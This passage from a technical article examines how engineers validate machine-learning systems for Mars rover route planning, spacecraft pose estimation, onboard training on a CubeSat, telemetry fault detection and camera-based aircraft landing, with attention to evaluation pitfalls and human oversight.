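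Nobody at JPL could explain how Claude's billions of internal numbers led to a particular waypoint, but they didn't need to for these drives. A 246-metre route divides into about 25 ten-metre segments. An engineer can lay these over a map and check whether the rover can safely drive each one, using pictures and simulations that don't depend on Claude. The team then only has to claim that one route is safe on one day. To rely on an onboard terrain classifier, the team would have to make a claim about every picture it might process, because the signal delay of about twenty minutes prevents anyone from checking each output before the wheels reach the ground.

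Planners can also inspect ENav's choices between waypoints, at least afterwards. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a replay of the second drive that includes the paths the software considered at each moment. Planners use it to understand why the software chose one path over the others. Because ENav compares paths by explicit costs, such a replay can draw on the quantities that decided the route, whereas a saliency map for a neural network is not guaranteed to reflect what determined the network's output.

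Reviewers could correct the route at the ripples because they had better pictures than the planner. If the pictures are misleading, a bad route may get past Claude, the simulation and the reviewers, much as Summerland Trail got past human planners. The slip limit during the drive would then be the only protection left. Two successful drives are also far too few to show how often Claude's plans contain serious mistakes. The number and kind of corrections that engineers make over many plans would be a better measure.

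Review also requires staff. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route, which would help JPL because its rover team is short of people. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's operations team in about a year, cutting it by more than half, and that budget cuts allowed the mission to replace only 40% of them.

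## Satellites that steer by camera

A spacecraft approaching another one can't wait for its planners as easily as a rover can, because both craft are moving and the target may be tumbling. To refuel a satellite or remove a dead one, the approaching craft must keep estimating the target's pose, its position and orientation relative to the camera. Many targets have no working radio link and no markers to guide a docking. A laser sensor would help, but Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, cite one that weighs 12–15 kg and draws about 71 watts. A camera is much lighter, so engineers of small spacecraft would like to rely on one alone.

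Labels are even harder to get for this task than for Martian sand. Spacecraft rarely meet at close range, so hardly any photographs exist, and a person couldn't judge the pose from one to the nearest degree. Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) had only 25 flight photographs of their target, a small satellite called Tango, when they published *SPEED+*, a large data set for pose estimation.

### A half-size satellite in a dark room

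SPEED+ has 59,960 rendered images for training, which the rendering software labels exactly, and 9,531 photographs for testing. The photographs show a half-scale model in a black-painted room at Stanford University, where one robot arm holds the model and another carries the camera. Twelve tracking cameras follow infrared markers on both. Their measurements, combined with the arms' position readings, give the pose to within millimetres and a fraction of a degree at close range. Light boxes imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth in 6,740 of the photographs (the "lightbox" set), and a powerful lamp imitates direct sunlight in the other 2,791 (the "sunlamp" set).

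Most of the successful systems work in stages. Software crops the picture around the satellite, and a network marks where each of a set of known points, such as corners and antenna tips, appears in the crop. Ordinary geometry does the rest. The engineers have a 3D model of the satellite, so they know the position Xᵢ of each point on it, and a solver looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

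Σ ‖uᵢ − π(R Xᵢ + t)‖²

where uᵢ is the place the network marked for point i, and π is the camera's rule for turning a position in space into a position in the picture. An engineer can check the geometry line by line, but not the network.

Park and colleagues trained three existing networks on the rendered images alone. The best had an average orientation error of 1.51° on renders kept out of training, but 34.7° on the lightbox photographs and 47.8° on the sunlamp ones. To test whether the photographs were just too hard, they trained another of the networks on some of the photographs and tested it on the rest. Its error was about 6° on lightbox and 5° on sunlamp, compared with 44.5° and 81° when trained on renders. So the photographs contain enough information to estimate the pose, and most of the error came from training on renders.

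### Adapting to the photographs

From October 2021 to March 2022, the European Space Agency (ESA) and Stanford ran *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021), a competition to close this gap. Teams received the labelled renders and the photographs without their labels. The score for each photograph was the orientation error in radians plus the position error as a fraction of the distance. According to ESA's final table, the winner on the lightbox photographs averaged 0.0556 + 0.0179 = 0.0735, which corresponds to an orientation error of about 3.2° and a position error equivalent to 18 cm at 10 metres. The winner on the sunlamp photographs had an orientation error of about 2.7°.

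Many teams did far worse. Random guesses at orientation are wrong by about 126° on average, and the organisers' own baseline did no better on the lightbox photographs. Eleven of the 36 teams finished within five degrees of that figure, although some of them had submitted only once.

The winners used the unlabelled photographs in training. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, explain that both winning teams added a second network, trained to classify each picture as a render or a photograph from the first network's predictions. The first network was trained to make predictions that did not reveal the difference. The sunlamp winner also used pseudo-labels, which meant running its network on the unlabelled photographs and training on the resulting predictions as if they were correct. The runners-up describe a similar scheme in *Spacecraft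 Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), with a filter for unreliable predictions. Without a good filter, a network trained this way can become more confident in its mistakes.

The network in *DOPER* (Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay, 2026) started with a score of about 0.20 on both sets of photographs. Training on another 10,000 renders with more varied lighting and lens flare lowered it to 0.123 on lightbox and 0.103 on sunlamp. Repeated rounds of adaptation to the unlabelled photographs lowered it further, to 0.047 and 0.058. Gross failures fell from 461 to 14 on lightbox and from 153 to 2 on sunlamp. But the network was tested on the same photographs it had adapted to, and Hadfield and colleagues say the results evaluate adaptation to that pool of images.

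Park and D'Amico object that a real mission couldn't adapt this way before launch, because it has no pictures of the target in space until it gets there. Full training on board would also require a large collection of renders and more computing power than most satellites have. They would train the network on renders alone, make it as robust as possible, and fine-tune it a little in orbit once the navigation software has a steady estimate of the pose to use as a label. If the network is too inaccurate for that estimate to settle, the fine-tuning has no labels to use.

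Networks trained only on renders have meanwhile overtaken the 2022 winners.

| System | Used the laboratory photographs in training? | Lightbox error | Sunlamp error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best early network, Park and colleagues | No | 34.7° | 47.8° |
| Competition winners, 2022 | Yes, without labels | 3.2° | 2.7° |
| EagerNet, 2023 | No | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| FastPose-ViT, 2025 | No | 12.3° | 18.3° |
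| Church and Nikolian, 2026 | No | 1.17° | 1.56° |

Unlike the other systems, *FastPose-ViT* (2025) estimates the pose directly, without marking points and solving for the geometry. Park and colleagues noticed in 2021 that a network which marked points as bright spots on a map lost much less accuracy on the photographs than networks built in other ways. This doesn't prove that the readable geometry helps, since the systems also differ in other respects.

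Church and Nikolian started from DINOv3, a successor to the DINOv2 network in the rover work, and trained small matrices added inside it without changing its original numbers. Enlarging the network from about 300 million adjustable numbers to 840 million roughly halved the number of catastrophic errors, which they define as errors of more than 30°. Their best system, which combines twelve passes through the network for each photograph, failed on 13 of the 9,531.

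Thirteen failures, or about one in 730 pictures, is a remarkable result by the standards of 2021. At that rate, an approaching spacecraft that took a picture every second would have a failure every twelve minutes on average. A Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a prediction from the previous ones, can compensate for an occasional bad estimate. In tests on two laboratory sequences, Hadfield and colleagues used one to cut their average orientation errors from 7.2° and 2.4° to below 1°. But failures in near-darkness or strong glare would presumably come in runs, since the light changes little from one second to the next, and this would leave the filter with fewer good measurements to use.

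Checking the geometry doesn't catch most of these failures either. Tango is nearly symmetrical, and the network sometimes marks mirrored positions for the points, which gives a consistent solution with a plausible distance but the wrong orientation. The network's confidence is more useful. For a single 840-million-parameter network, discarding the least confident 2% of pictures removed every catastrophic error. Church and Nikolian found that cut-off by looking at the same pictures afterwards, so nobody knows yet whether it would work on others.

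They also cropped the pictures using the true pose, which makes the task easier than it would be in flight, and used the photographs to choose between settings. When they chose some of the settings on the even-numbered photographs and tested on the odd-numbered ones, the errors hardly changed. But researchers have been comparing methods on these 9,531 photographs for five years, so a method that happens to suit the Stanford room has had many chances to be selected.

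### What the dark room leaves out

The laboratory photographs are a real test in one important sense, because they show a physical object through a real lens, with flare, stray reflections and overexposed metal that the renders lack. The arms can also produce thousands of combinations of angle and lighting, and no mission would fly just to collect that data. When a network fails on these photographs, engineers have a good reason not to fly it.

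Passing a test on laboratory photographs of a mock-up of the Tango satellite is weaker evidence than passing one in orbit. Park and D'Amico point out that the mock-up is inexpensive and its surfaces differ from the real satellite's, and that both cameras and targets deteriorate in space in ways that are hard to predict. The photographs also show infrared markers and mounting holes that Tango never had. Park and colleagues also made the test easier by removing sunlamp photographs with glare so strong that a person couldn't even roughly judge the pose. That is reasonable for a competition, but such glare will still occur in orbit.

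The 25 flight photographs are the only direct check on all this. One of the early networks had about the same spread of errors on them as on the laboratory photographs, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the laboratory is a workable substitute. Their other results fit that conclusion less well. When they trained the same network on renders with randomised textures, its average orientation error fell from 86° to 21° on the flight photographs, but only from 44.5° to 36° on lightbox. Its average position error on the flight photographs rose from 2.6 to 4.1 metres. With only 25 pictures, some of this is probably chance. Even a perfect score on 25 independent pictures would be consistent with a failure rate of about 11%.

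Carmakers can collect more data by driving. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) says this gap is much harder to close in space because the equivalent "road tests" are prohibitively expensive.

### A CubeSat that learned to find the Moon

*Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in space by a team from the California Institute of Technology and The Aerospace Corporation. Their CubeSat, about the size of a large shoebox, carried a thermal camera and a small commercial graphics processor at an altitude of about 500 km. Over roughly a year, the team trained a neural network on board to outline the Moon in thermal images, then used it to turn the spacecraft towards the Moon. Other satellites had trained models in orbit before, but on weaker processors.

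The network, Fast-SCNN, is small enough to run quickly on such a computer. A small network trained from scratch on a few dozen images would tend to memorise them, so the team first gave it some general knowledge of images through distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher was DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The training took place on the ground, with about 14 million everyday pictures, and each round had four steps:

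1. The computer passes a batch of pictures through DINO, which divides each into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and describes every square with 384 numbers. A picture of 640 × 512 pixels gives a grid of 40 × 32 squares.
2. It passes the same pictures through Fast-SCNN, whose grid is twice as fine in each direction, here 80 × 64, also with 384 numbers at each place.
3. It enlarges DINO's grid to the same size by interpolation and calculates loss = ‖z_student − enlarged z_teacher‖², the sum of the squared differences.
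4. It adjusts Fast-SCNN slightly to reduce the loss and leaves DINO unchanged.

Suppose two of DINO's numbers for some place are 0.8 and −0.2, and Fast-SCNN produces 0.5 and 0.1. The squared differences add 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 to the loss. If training moves Fast-SCNN's numbers to 0.7 and −0.1, the contribution falls to 0.02. As with the contrastive pretraining in the rover work, nobody has to label anything, because DINO's output serves as the correct answer.

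Everyday pictures have three colour channels and thermal images have one, so the team averaged the first layer's weights over the three colours. They could then train the network on labelled examples of the Moon.

On a public collection of 3,117 spacecraft pictures, distillation raised the average overlap score from 0.683 to 0.756. The gain was larger when the team trained on only 12.5% of the data (0.537 to 0.636). On the team's own pictures, which were less varied, distillation made almost no difference with the full training set. These tests were all done on the ground. The team never trained the undistilled version in orbit, so the flight doesn't show how much of the success with the Moon came from DINO.

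### Forty images, eight of them for testing

The team selected 40 of the many thermal images that the spacecraft had sent down, covering different phases of the Moon and including overexposed pictures. People on the ground outlined the Moon in each image, and the team sent the labels up. The upload was 172 kilobytes, compared with 6.5 megabytes for a trained network. The spacecraft then trained a network for about 13 minutes, reaching an average overlap score above 0.9.

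The team split the 40 images 75/5/20, with 30 for training, 2 for checking progress and 8 for testing. Even if the eight test images were independent and the network handled them all correctly, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 31%. The test images were also not a random sample of what the camera would see, because people had picked them from the same archive as the other 32.

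The score can also be high even when the network marks the Moon less accurately, because it averages the overlap for each class. If the classes are Moon and background, the background fills nearly all of the picture and is very easy to get right. Suppose the Moon covers 1,000 pixels of a 640 × 512 picture. If the network marks 1,000 pixels as Moon and 889 of them are correct, the overlap for the Moon is 889/1,111, or 0.80. The overlap for the background is above 0.999, so the average is 0.90.

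The experiment was still reasonable, because Lupu and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the technology and the Moon is an easy target. They write that relying on labelled data becomes restrictive for more complex tasks, and that labels are often impractical to get in space.

### The same network, with errors of 580 pixels and 7

To point at the Moon, the software takes the centre of the region the network marked and passes it through a Kalman filter based on the assumption that the Moon moves steadily across the picture. It sends the result to the attitude control system, which turns the spacecraft. A code crash ended the first attempt, in November 2025, and the filter diverged in December. The team then retrained the network in orbit and used that version unchanged for all five runs in January 2026.

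| Run | Pictures per second | Control gain | Frames in buffer | Mean error (pixels) | Error after 3 minutes (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 1 | 2 | 4 | 199.7 | 188.1 |
| 9 January | 1 | 2 | 1 | 579.8 | 2,356.6 |
| 10 January | 2 | 1 | 1 | 176.8 | 37.0 |
| 26 January | 2 | ½ | 1 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 30 January | 2 | ½ | 1 | 13.5 | 1.2 |

The error is the distance from the centre of the picture to the point where the software aimed the spacecraft. The corner of the picture is only 410 pixels from the centre, so a mean of 579.8 can't be the distance to a Moon in view. In some of the early runs, the team had not limited the filter's output to the picture, so it could fall far outside. The measure also depends on the system's own estimate of the Moon's position. If the network had locked on to a warm patch of cloud, the error could have been just as small. An independent check is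 possible because the Moon's true direction can be calculated from the date and the orbit, but this would not work for an unknown piece of debris.

The faults the team found were outside the network. Someone had mistakenly set the control gain to 2. The gain determines how far the spacecraft turns for a given error, so when the Moon was 10 pixels left of centre, the software ordered a turn of 20 pixels. The camera software also held four frames in a buffer, so at one frame per second the network received images that were several seconds old.

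A simplified calculation shows why the combination is so harmful. Let eₖ be the error at step k, let g be the gain, and suppose that each turn is based on the picture from one step earlier. Then

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − g·eₖ₋₁

If the error is 10 pixels at two steps in a row, then with g = 2 the next errors are −10, −30, −10 and 50, and the swings keep growing. With g = 1, which would be perfect if there were no delay, they are 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, and this cycle repeats forever. With g = ½ they are 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0, and the spacecraft settles. This calculation leaves out the time a real spacecraft takes to turn, but the pattern fits the January runs.

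We can't tell from the runs how much each repair contributed. The team cut the buffer to one frame before the run of 9 January, which was surely an improvement, yet that run had the worst result of all. For 10 January they changed the picture rate, the gain and the filter's timing together and added some smoothing. They later judged the smoothing counterproductive, and the final step, from 176.8 pixels to 7.4, combined its removal with a lower gain. Two good runs with the same settings are encouraging, but that is a small sample.

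No labelled test set, however large, could have exposed these faults, because the next stored image is the same whatever the network answers. On the spacecraft, each answer turns the camera and so changes the next image, and errors in the gain or timing matter only when this feedback is present. The network was the same on 9 January and 26 January, so engineers who judged the system by its overlap score would have expected it to work on both days.

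A ground test of the complete workload had already caught a different fault. The team had first tested the power supply by loading the processor with continuous matrix multiplications, which use more power on average than training a network does, and the supply passed. But when they ran the real training program on a test copy of the hardware, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds, because training draws current in short spikes that the spacecraft's supply could not deliver. Running the processor in a lower-power mode solved the problem.

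The team could diagnose the fault in January because most of the chain is readable. The network outputs an outline that an engineer can lay over the thermal image to check whether it lines up with the Moon. The filter works with a position and a speed in pixels, and the logs record both alongside the commands to the spacecraft. If the outline is right and the command is twice as large as it should be, the mistake must be in the few lines of ordinary code between them. If the team had trained one network to produce turning commands directly from images, they would have had no gain to look up and might well have responded by collecting more labels.

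After the repairs, a small wobble remained, which Lupu and colleagues attribute to the network's ragged outline of the Moon's edge. They could identify and correct the wrong number for the gain, but for the outline they could only suggest more accurate segmentation, better detection of unfamiliar images and more tuning of the filter.

The spacecraft could also tolerate failures. It had no engine, its antennas worked in almost any orientation, the experimental computer was usually on for less than an hour at a time, and a separate flight computer could shut that computer down. Swinging past the Moon for three minutes did no damage. Engineers planning an approach to within a few metres of another satellite would have to find a wrong gain beforehand, by running the whole loop in a simulator or in a room like Stanford's.

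## Detecting faults in spacecraft telemetry

The CubeSat team traced the spacecraft's pointing errors to a wrong gain by reading logs of its measurements and commands. Every spacecraft sends down such data, called telemetry, in separate streams, or channels. A channel might carry a battery voltage, the temperature of a fuel tank or the status of an instrument, and a large spacecraft has thousands of channels. Engineers on the ground watch them for faults and compare them with the record of commands they sent.

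A fixed limit triggers an alarm when a reading leaves its allowed range, such as when a battery gets too hot. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes limits as still the most widely used method in the aerospace industry, because they need little computing power and are easy to understand. But limits can't catch a fault that keeps every reading inside the allowed range. If a heater that normally switches on and off every 40 minutes gets stuck on, the temperature may stay within its limits for hours.

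There are few past faults on which to train a network. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, describe one mission with 118 labelled anomalies in 14 years and another with 31 in three and a half years. Spacecraft also differ in their equipment, orbits and channels, so examples from one are of limited use for another. Telemetry alone is often not enough to tell whether anything went wrong. For example, a routine reset commanded by operators can look much the same as an uncommanded one, which is a fault.

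### Predicting the next reading

Hundman and colleagues at JPL taught networks what normal telemetry looks like, so they didn't need fault labels for training. Their system, later known as Telemanom, has one small network per channel. Each is an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads a series in order and carries forward a summary of earlier values. It receives the channel's last 250 values and a record of which parts of the spacecraft were sent commands, and predicts the next value. The error is the difference between the predicted and measured values.

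Normal but abrupt changes also cause brief errors, so the program smooths the errors with a moving average. It then sets a threshold

ε = μ + zσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the recent smoothed errors. The program tries values of z from 2.5 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest

score = (Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + r²)

Here n is the number of errors above the threshold, r is the number of separate runs they form, and Δμ and Δσ are how much the mean and standard deviation fall when those errors are removed.

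Suppose that nine of ten smoothed errors are 1 and the tenth is 11. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, so z = 2.5 gives a threshold of 9.5, and only the 11 exceeds it. Without the 11, the mean falls by half and the standard deviation falls to zero, which gives a score of (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75. In a longer record, a threshold that flagged four errors in four separate places would give a denominator of 4 + 16 = 20. The numerator cannot exceed 2, so the score would be at most 0.1. The rule therefore favours thresholds that raise a few alarms accounting for most of the unusual error.

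The last step, called pruning, cancels alarms that barely stand out. The program lists the peaks of the flagged runs from highest to lowest, followed by the highest peak it did not flag. In an example from Hundman and colleagues, the three peaks are 0.01396, 0.01072 and 0.00994, so the first drop is 23% and the second is 7%. With a minimum drop of 10%, the program keeps the first alarm and cancels the second.

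Testing the system still required labels. Hundman and colleagues went through incident reports for the Curiosity rover and SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, and marked 105 anomalous stretches of telemetry by hand. The system found 84 of them (80.0%) and raised 12 false alarms, so 87.5% of its alarms were correct. Without pruning, it would have found 89 anomalies but raised 93 false alarms.

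The detector found 90% of the anomalies that well-set limits would probably also catch, but only 69% of those that were unusual only in context. It found 86% of the anomalies on the SMAP satellite and 69% on the Curiosity rover. SMAP's work is routine, while the rover did some things that did not appear in the few days of telemetry used for training, which is a case of distribution shift.

### A hundred false alarms for ten faults

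Hundman and colleagues considered their 87.5% precision too optimistic because they had tested only the five days around each known anomaly and left out channels where nothing had gone wrong. This made faults far more common in the test than in normal operation, which has a large effect on the share of alarms that are correct.

A hypothetical detector catches every fault and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of normal time windows. If 10 of 100,000 windows contain faults, it raises 10 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 11 is correct. On test data with 200 faults in 100,000 windows, the same detector would still raise about 100 false alarms, but about two thirds of its alarms would be correct.

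If each window is five minutes long, 100,000 windows cover nearly a year, so 100 false alarms is about two a week. A control team could probably handle that. But if 700 channels each have their own detector with this false-alarm rate, the team would get about 200 false alarms a day.

A pilot version of Telemanom, started in October 2017, has monitored more than 700 SMAP channels. It soon found several confirmed anomalies, but Hundman and colleagues named false alarms as a major obstacle to wider use, because investigating even a couple of them can discourage engineers from using the system. One of their remedies was to let engineers mark alarms as false, so that the system could require a higher score before raising another alarm on that channel. This reduces false alarms but relies on people to supply labels, one alarm at a time.

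Normal telemetry is plentiful, so a team can measure a detector's false-alarm rate quite well. The miss rate is much harder to measure because labelled faults are scarce. Even if the 10 faults in the example are independent and the detector catches them all, the result rules out only miss rates above about 26%.

### Benchmarks with wrong labels

Researchers compare detectors on shared collections of labelled data, and the NASA collection that Hundman and colleagues released became one of the most popular. Wu and Keogh (2020) argued in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that researchers should abandon it and three others.

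Wu and Keogh's first complaint is that most of the anomalies are trivial, meaning that a single line of basic code can find them. In about half of the NASA cases, the readings change by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly goes flat, which a program can catch by checking for three identical values in a row. Wu and Keogh thought that perhaps 10% of the NASA cases were even mildly challenging. They also searched for one-line rules for a collection from Yahoo and solved 316 of its 367 series.

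This comparison slightly favours the one-line rules, because Wu and Keogh fitted the numbers in the Yahoo rules to each series separately. A real detector has to work on thousands of channels without anyone knowing what the next fault will look like. Still, if a one-line rule can pass a test, a neural network's success on it is no evidence that the network was needed.

The wrong labels are harder to excuse. In one Curiosity channel, the signal freezes three times in much the same way, but only one freeze is labelled. A detector that flags all three is scored as having raised two false alarms. Wu and Keogh accept that the labellers may have known something that isn't in the data. An outsider can't find out whether the two unlabelled freezes were planned.

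Some series also contain far too many anomalies. In three of the NASA series, a single stretch labelled anomalous makes up more than half of the test data, which inflates a detector's score for the reason explained above.

According to *PaAno* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, recent studies have still often used flawed data and a scoring method called point adjustment, which can inflate results. Under point adjustment, a detector that flags any one reading in a labelled anomaly gets credit for all of them. If an anomaly lasts 1,000 readings, a program that flags 1% of readings at random is almost certain to flag at least one of them and so get credit for all 1,000.

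### ESA's annotated missions

Kotowski and colleagues built ESA's benchmark, ESA-ADB, partly in response to Wu and Keogh. They asked spacecraft operators which missions had faults that limit checks miss, and chose three. They published the data from all three but dropped one from the benchmark because its few anomalies were trivial and its data had many gaps.

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
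| Length of record | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels monitored for faults | 58 of 76 | 47 of 100 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |

A rare nominal event is unusual but planned or expected, such as a manoeuvre, a calibration or an eclipse. The operators would accept an alarm the first time each kind of event occurs, but not after that.

The labelling began with ESA's incident reports, but these usually give approximate times, list a small fraction of the affected channels, and often leave out well-known problems. The machine-learning engineers therefore searched the whole record for suspicious events, ran several detectors over it to find what people had overlooked, and revised the labels with the operators over several rounds. According to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), preparing the data took the engineers and operators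 more than a year. Kotowski and colleagues still expect some labels to be wrong. A fault that neither the people nor the detectors noticed has no label, so missing it doesn't lower a detector's score.

The main score is designed around false alarms. It counts whole events, so a long anomaly weighs no more than a short one, and combines recall, here the share of labelled events found, with corrected precision. Corrected precision is the share of alarms that are correct, multiplied by the share of normal time in which the detector stays silent. Without the multiplication, a detector could raise one endless alarm, overlap every event and never be wrong. The score is

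F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424 give an F0.5 score of 0.786. Swapping the two figures lowers the score to 0.48, because false alarms reduce it more than missed faults do.

Those first two figures come from running an adapted Telemanom on six channels of Mission 1. With all 58 channels, its precision fell to 0.050 and its score to 0.061, which was still the best of the standard methods. More channels give more opportunities for false alarms, and because the channels are connected, a mistake in one often spreads to others. The adapted version also relies on labels, which Kotowski and colleagues used to remove anomalies from the training data. They chose the pruning threshold by hand.

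On 11 channels of Mission 2, a much simpler method called Windowed iForest, which looks for readings that are easy to separate from the rest, scored 0.949. A high score on Mission 2 mostly reflects how well a method finds events that the operators had planned, because the scores count rare nominal events as targets and nearly all the events in Mission 2 are of that kind. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only anomalies, nine events remained, and no method could accurately identify them.

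### Competition entries and newer models

An ESA competition on Mission 1 used the same definition of success, so teams had to flag both planned and unplanned events. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that did learn from labelled anomalies. The program extracts short pieces, called shapelets, from known anomalies and measures how closely each new stretch of telemetry matches them. Further models combine these measurements with simple statistics, first within each channel and then across channels. Allegrini and Pompei report top-tier results for the entry.

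Two other papers from 2026 report results on all channels of both missions.

| Source | Fault labels used to train the detector? | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard method, Kotowski and colleagues | Only to leave anomalies out of the training data | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| Best model, Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | 0.781 | 0.279 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | No | 0.700 | 0.698 |

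The rows are only roughly comparable. Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, left out the correction for time spent in alarm. Their model that did best on Mission 1 scored only 0.172 on Mission 2. Their tables give the same five figures, to four decimal places, for one model in two experiments, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

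The third row is the most relevant to a mission without labelled data. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) retrain their detector every month on the previous month's telemetry, so it can be used from the second month of a mission. They set its threshold from the most extreme 2% of recent scores, aiming for about 1% of scores to exceed it.

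In practice the detector was in alarm for about 2% of normal time on Mission 1 and 20% on Mission 2. Part of the excess may come from merging alarms less than six hours apart into one. Merging gives operators fewer alarms to check, but when a detector is in alarm for a fifth of normal time, its alarms are little help in determining when a fault began.

Alcarria and colleagues also used a different kind of model for each mission, chosen by statistically comparing the complete records. An operator in the second month of a mission would not have those records. Alcarria and colleagues sensibly suggest running general-purpose detectors first and choosing a model later, but the published scores don't cover the early period before the operator can make an informed choice.

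### What an engineer needs from an alarm

An engineer who gets an alarm needs to know where to look. The operators who advised Kotowski and colleagues first check which subsystem is affected, such as power or temperature control, and then which channels. They would much rather have a list that misses some channels than one that includes irrelevant ones. Kotowski and colleagues therefore score detectors separately on how well they identify what is affected, and consider a detector that identifies no channels to be of little practical use.

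Telemanom's original design lets engineers check its alarms, because each network monitors a single channel. An alarm can show, for example, that the network predicted 28.1 volts and the sensor measured 26.9. This difference is certain to be what triggered the alarm, whereas a saliency map may not show the real cause. The alarm doesn't explain why the network predicted 28.1 volts, but an engineer who knows the battery can judge whether the prediction was reasonable.

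Much of this is lost when one model covers many channels. On all channels of Mission 1, the adapted Telemanom found most of the affected channels (recall 0.725), but its precision in identifying them was only 0.267, so the engineer would have to work through a list in which most entries are wrong. Several of the other standard methods in the benchmark give one overall score and don't identify the affected channels.

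It then helps the engineer to know whether something similar has happened before. If the alarm resembles a calibration from last spring, the engineer can check the command log and move on. Shapelets might help, since a program could display the past anomaly most similar to the new data, although Allegrini and Pompei use the matches only as input to further models. None of the 20 detectors that Kotowski and colleagues considered in detail could explicitly learn to recognise rare nominal events. A detector trained only on normal data has no record of past faults, so a mission that uses no labels also loses this kind of explanation.

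The detectors do not help the engineer choose a response. The same drop in voltage might call for switching to a spare unit or waiting until an eclipse ends, depending on the cause. ESA-ADB groups its events by cause, so researchers could test whether a detector identifies the right one, but none of its scores measures this or the choice of response.

Evidence from operators mostly concerns false alarms and timing. Besides the SMAP pilot, there is a survey by Kotowski and colleagues, who asked operators from several missions when an alarm is useful. The operators rated an early alarm as much worse than an equally late one, because when an alarm comes early they look at the telemetry, find nothing wrong and start to distrust the system. Neither the pilot nor the survey measured whether an explanation helps an engineer find a fault sooner.

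### Letting the spacecraft act on an alarm

Engineers on the ground can ignore a false alarm, though doing so takes some time and patience. But a spacecraft may be out of contact when a fault occurs, or so far away that help would arrive too late. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, includes fault detection and recovery among the tasks for onboard AI, and Kotowski and colleagues note a growing trend towards running detectors on board.

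The usual fallback is safe mode, in which a spacecraft shuts down everything it doesn't need, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. If the hypothetical detector triggered safe mode by itself, and engineers needed a day to restore normal work each time, its 100 false alarms a year would interrupt the mission for 100 days.

If a detector raises 10 real alarms and 100 false ones, acting on all of them is worthwhile only if an untreated fault does more than ten times as much harm as a needless response. Switching on a backup heater might easily meet this condition, but firing a thruster or permanently disconnecting a battery probably wouldn't. A single score such as F₀.₅ isn't enough to decide when to act, because it gives every false alarm the same weight whatever the spacecraft does in response.

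Timing also matters more on board than on the ground. ESA's operators ranked it low for ground operations, where telemetry often arrives in batches anyway. But an onboard alarm that comes after a battery has drained is useless, even if it is scored as a full detection.

Unlike the learned path-ranking proposed for Perseverance, a fault detector that can switch off equipment may damage a healthy spacecraft. One precaution is to keep the conventional limits in force and let the learned detector take only actions that engineers can reverse. Engineers would still have to test the detector together with its responses, in a simulator or on spare hardware, because switching off a heater, for example, changes the temperatures the detector receives next, much as each turn of the CubeSat changed its next image.

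## Landing aircraft by camera under European rules

On a clear day, a pilot lands by looking at the runway. Many airliners can also land automatically by following radio signals from equipment at the airport. But as Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues explain in *LARD* (2023), this equipment is expensive and automatic landings reduce how many aircraft an airport can handle per hour, so crews use them only in bad weather. A camera on the aircraft would need no ground equipment and could help a pilot who flies alone.

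The software must find the runway in the picture and calculate where the aircraft is relative to it. Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a system that works in stages, like most of the satellite systems. One network draws a box around the runway, and a second describes the runway's outline inside the box with six numbers. Conventional code then uses the runway's width, taken from a database, to convert the outline into a position and angle, and a Kalman filter smooths the results. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, has used this system as a test case to decide what evidence to ask for when an aircraft contains a neural network.

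### With and without a pilot

Aviation engineers first list the ways a function can fail and how serious each failure would be. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes how severity determines the function's assurance level, which ranges from E to A, the strictest. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) did this for Daedalean's system in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They considered two uses, guidance for a pilot flying by day in good visibility and fully autonomous landing.

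| Failure | Guidance for a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| No guidance, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of the monitoring function | Major | Catastrophic |
| Assurance level for guidance and monitoring | C | A |

The network and its errors could be identical in both columns. Wrong guidance is less serious with a pilot on board because the pilot can look out of the window and correct the approach, whereas an autonomous aircraft may fly into the ground. A warning from the monitor makes the same error minor in both cases. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the monitor, so the monitor needs the same assurance level as the guidance.

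### Learning assurance step by step

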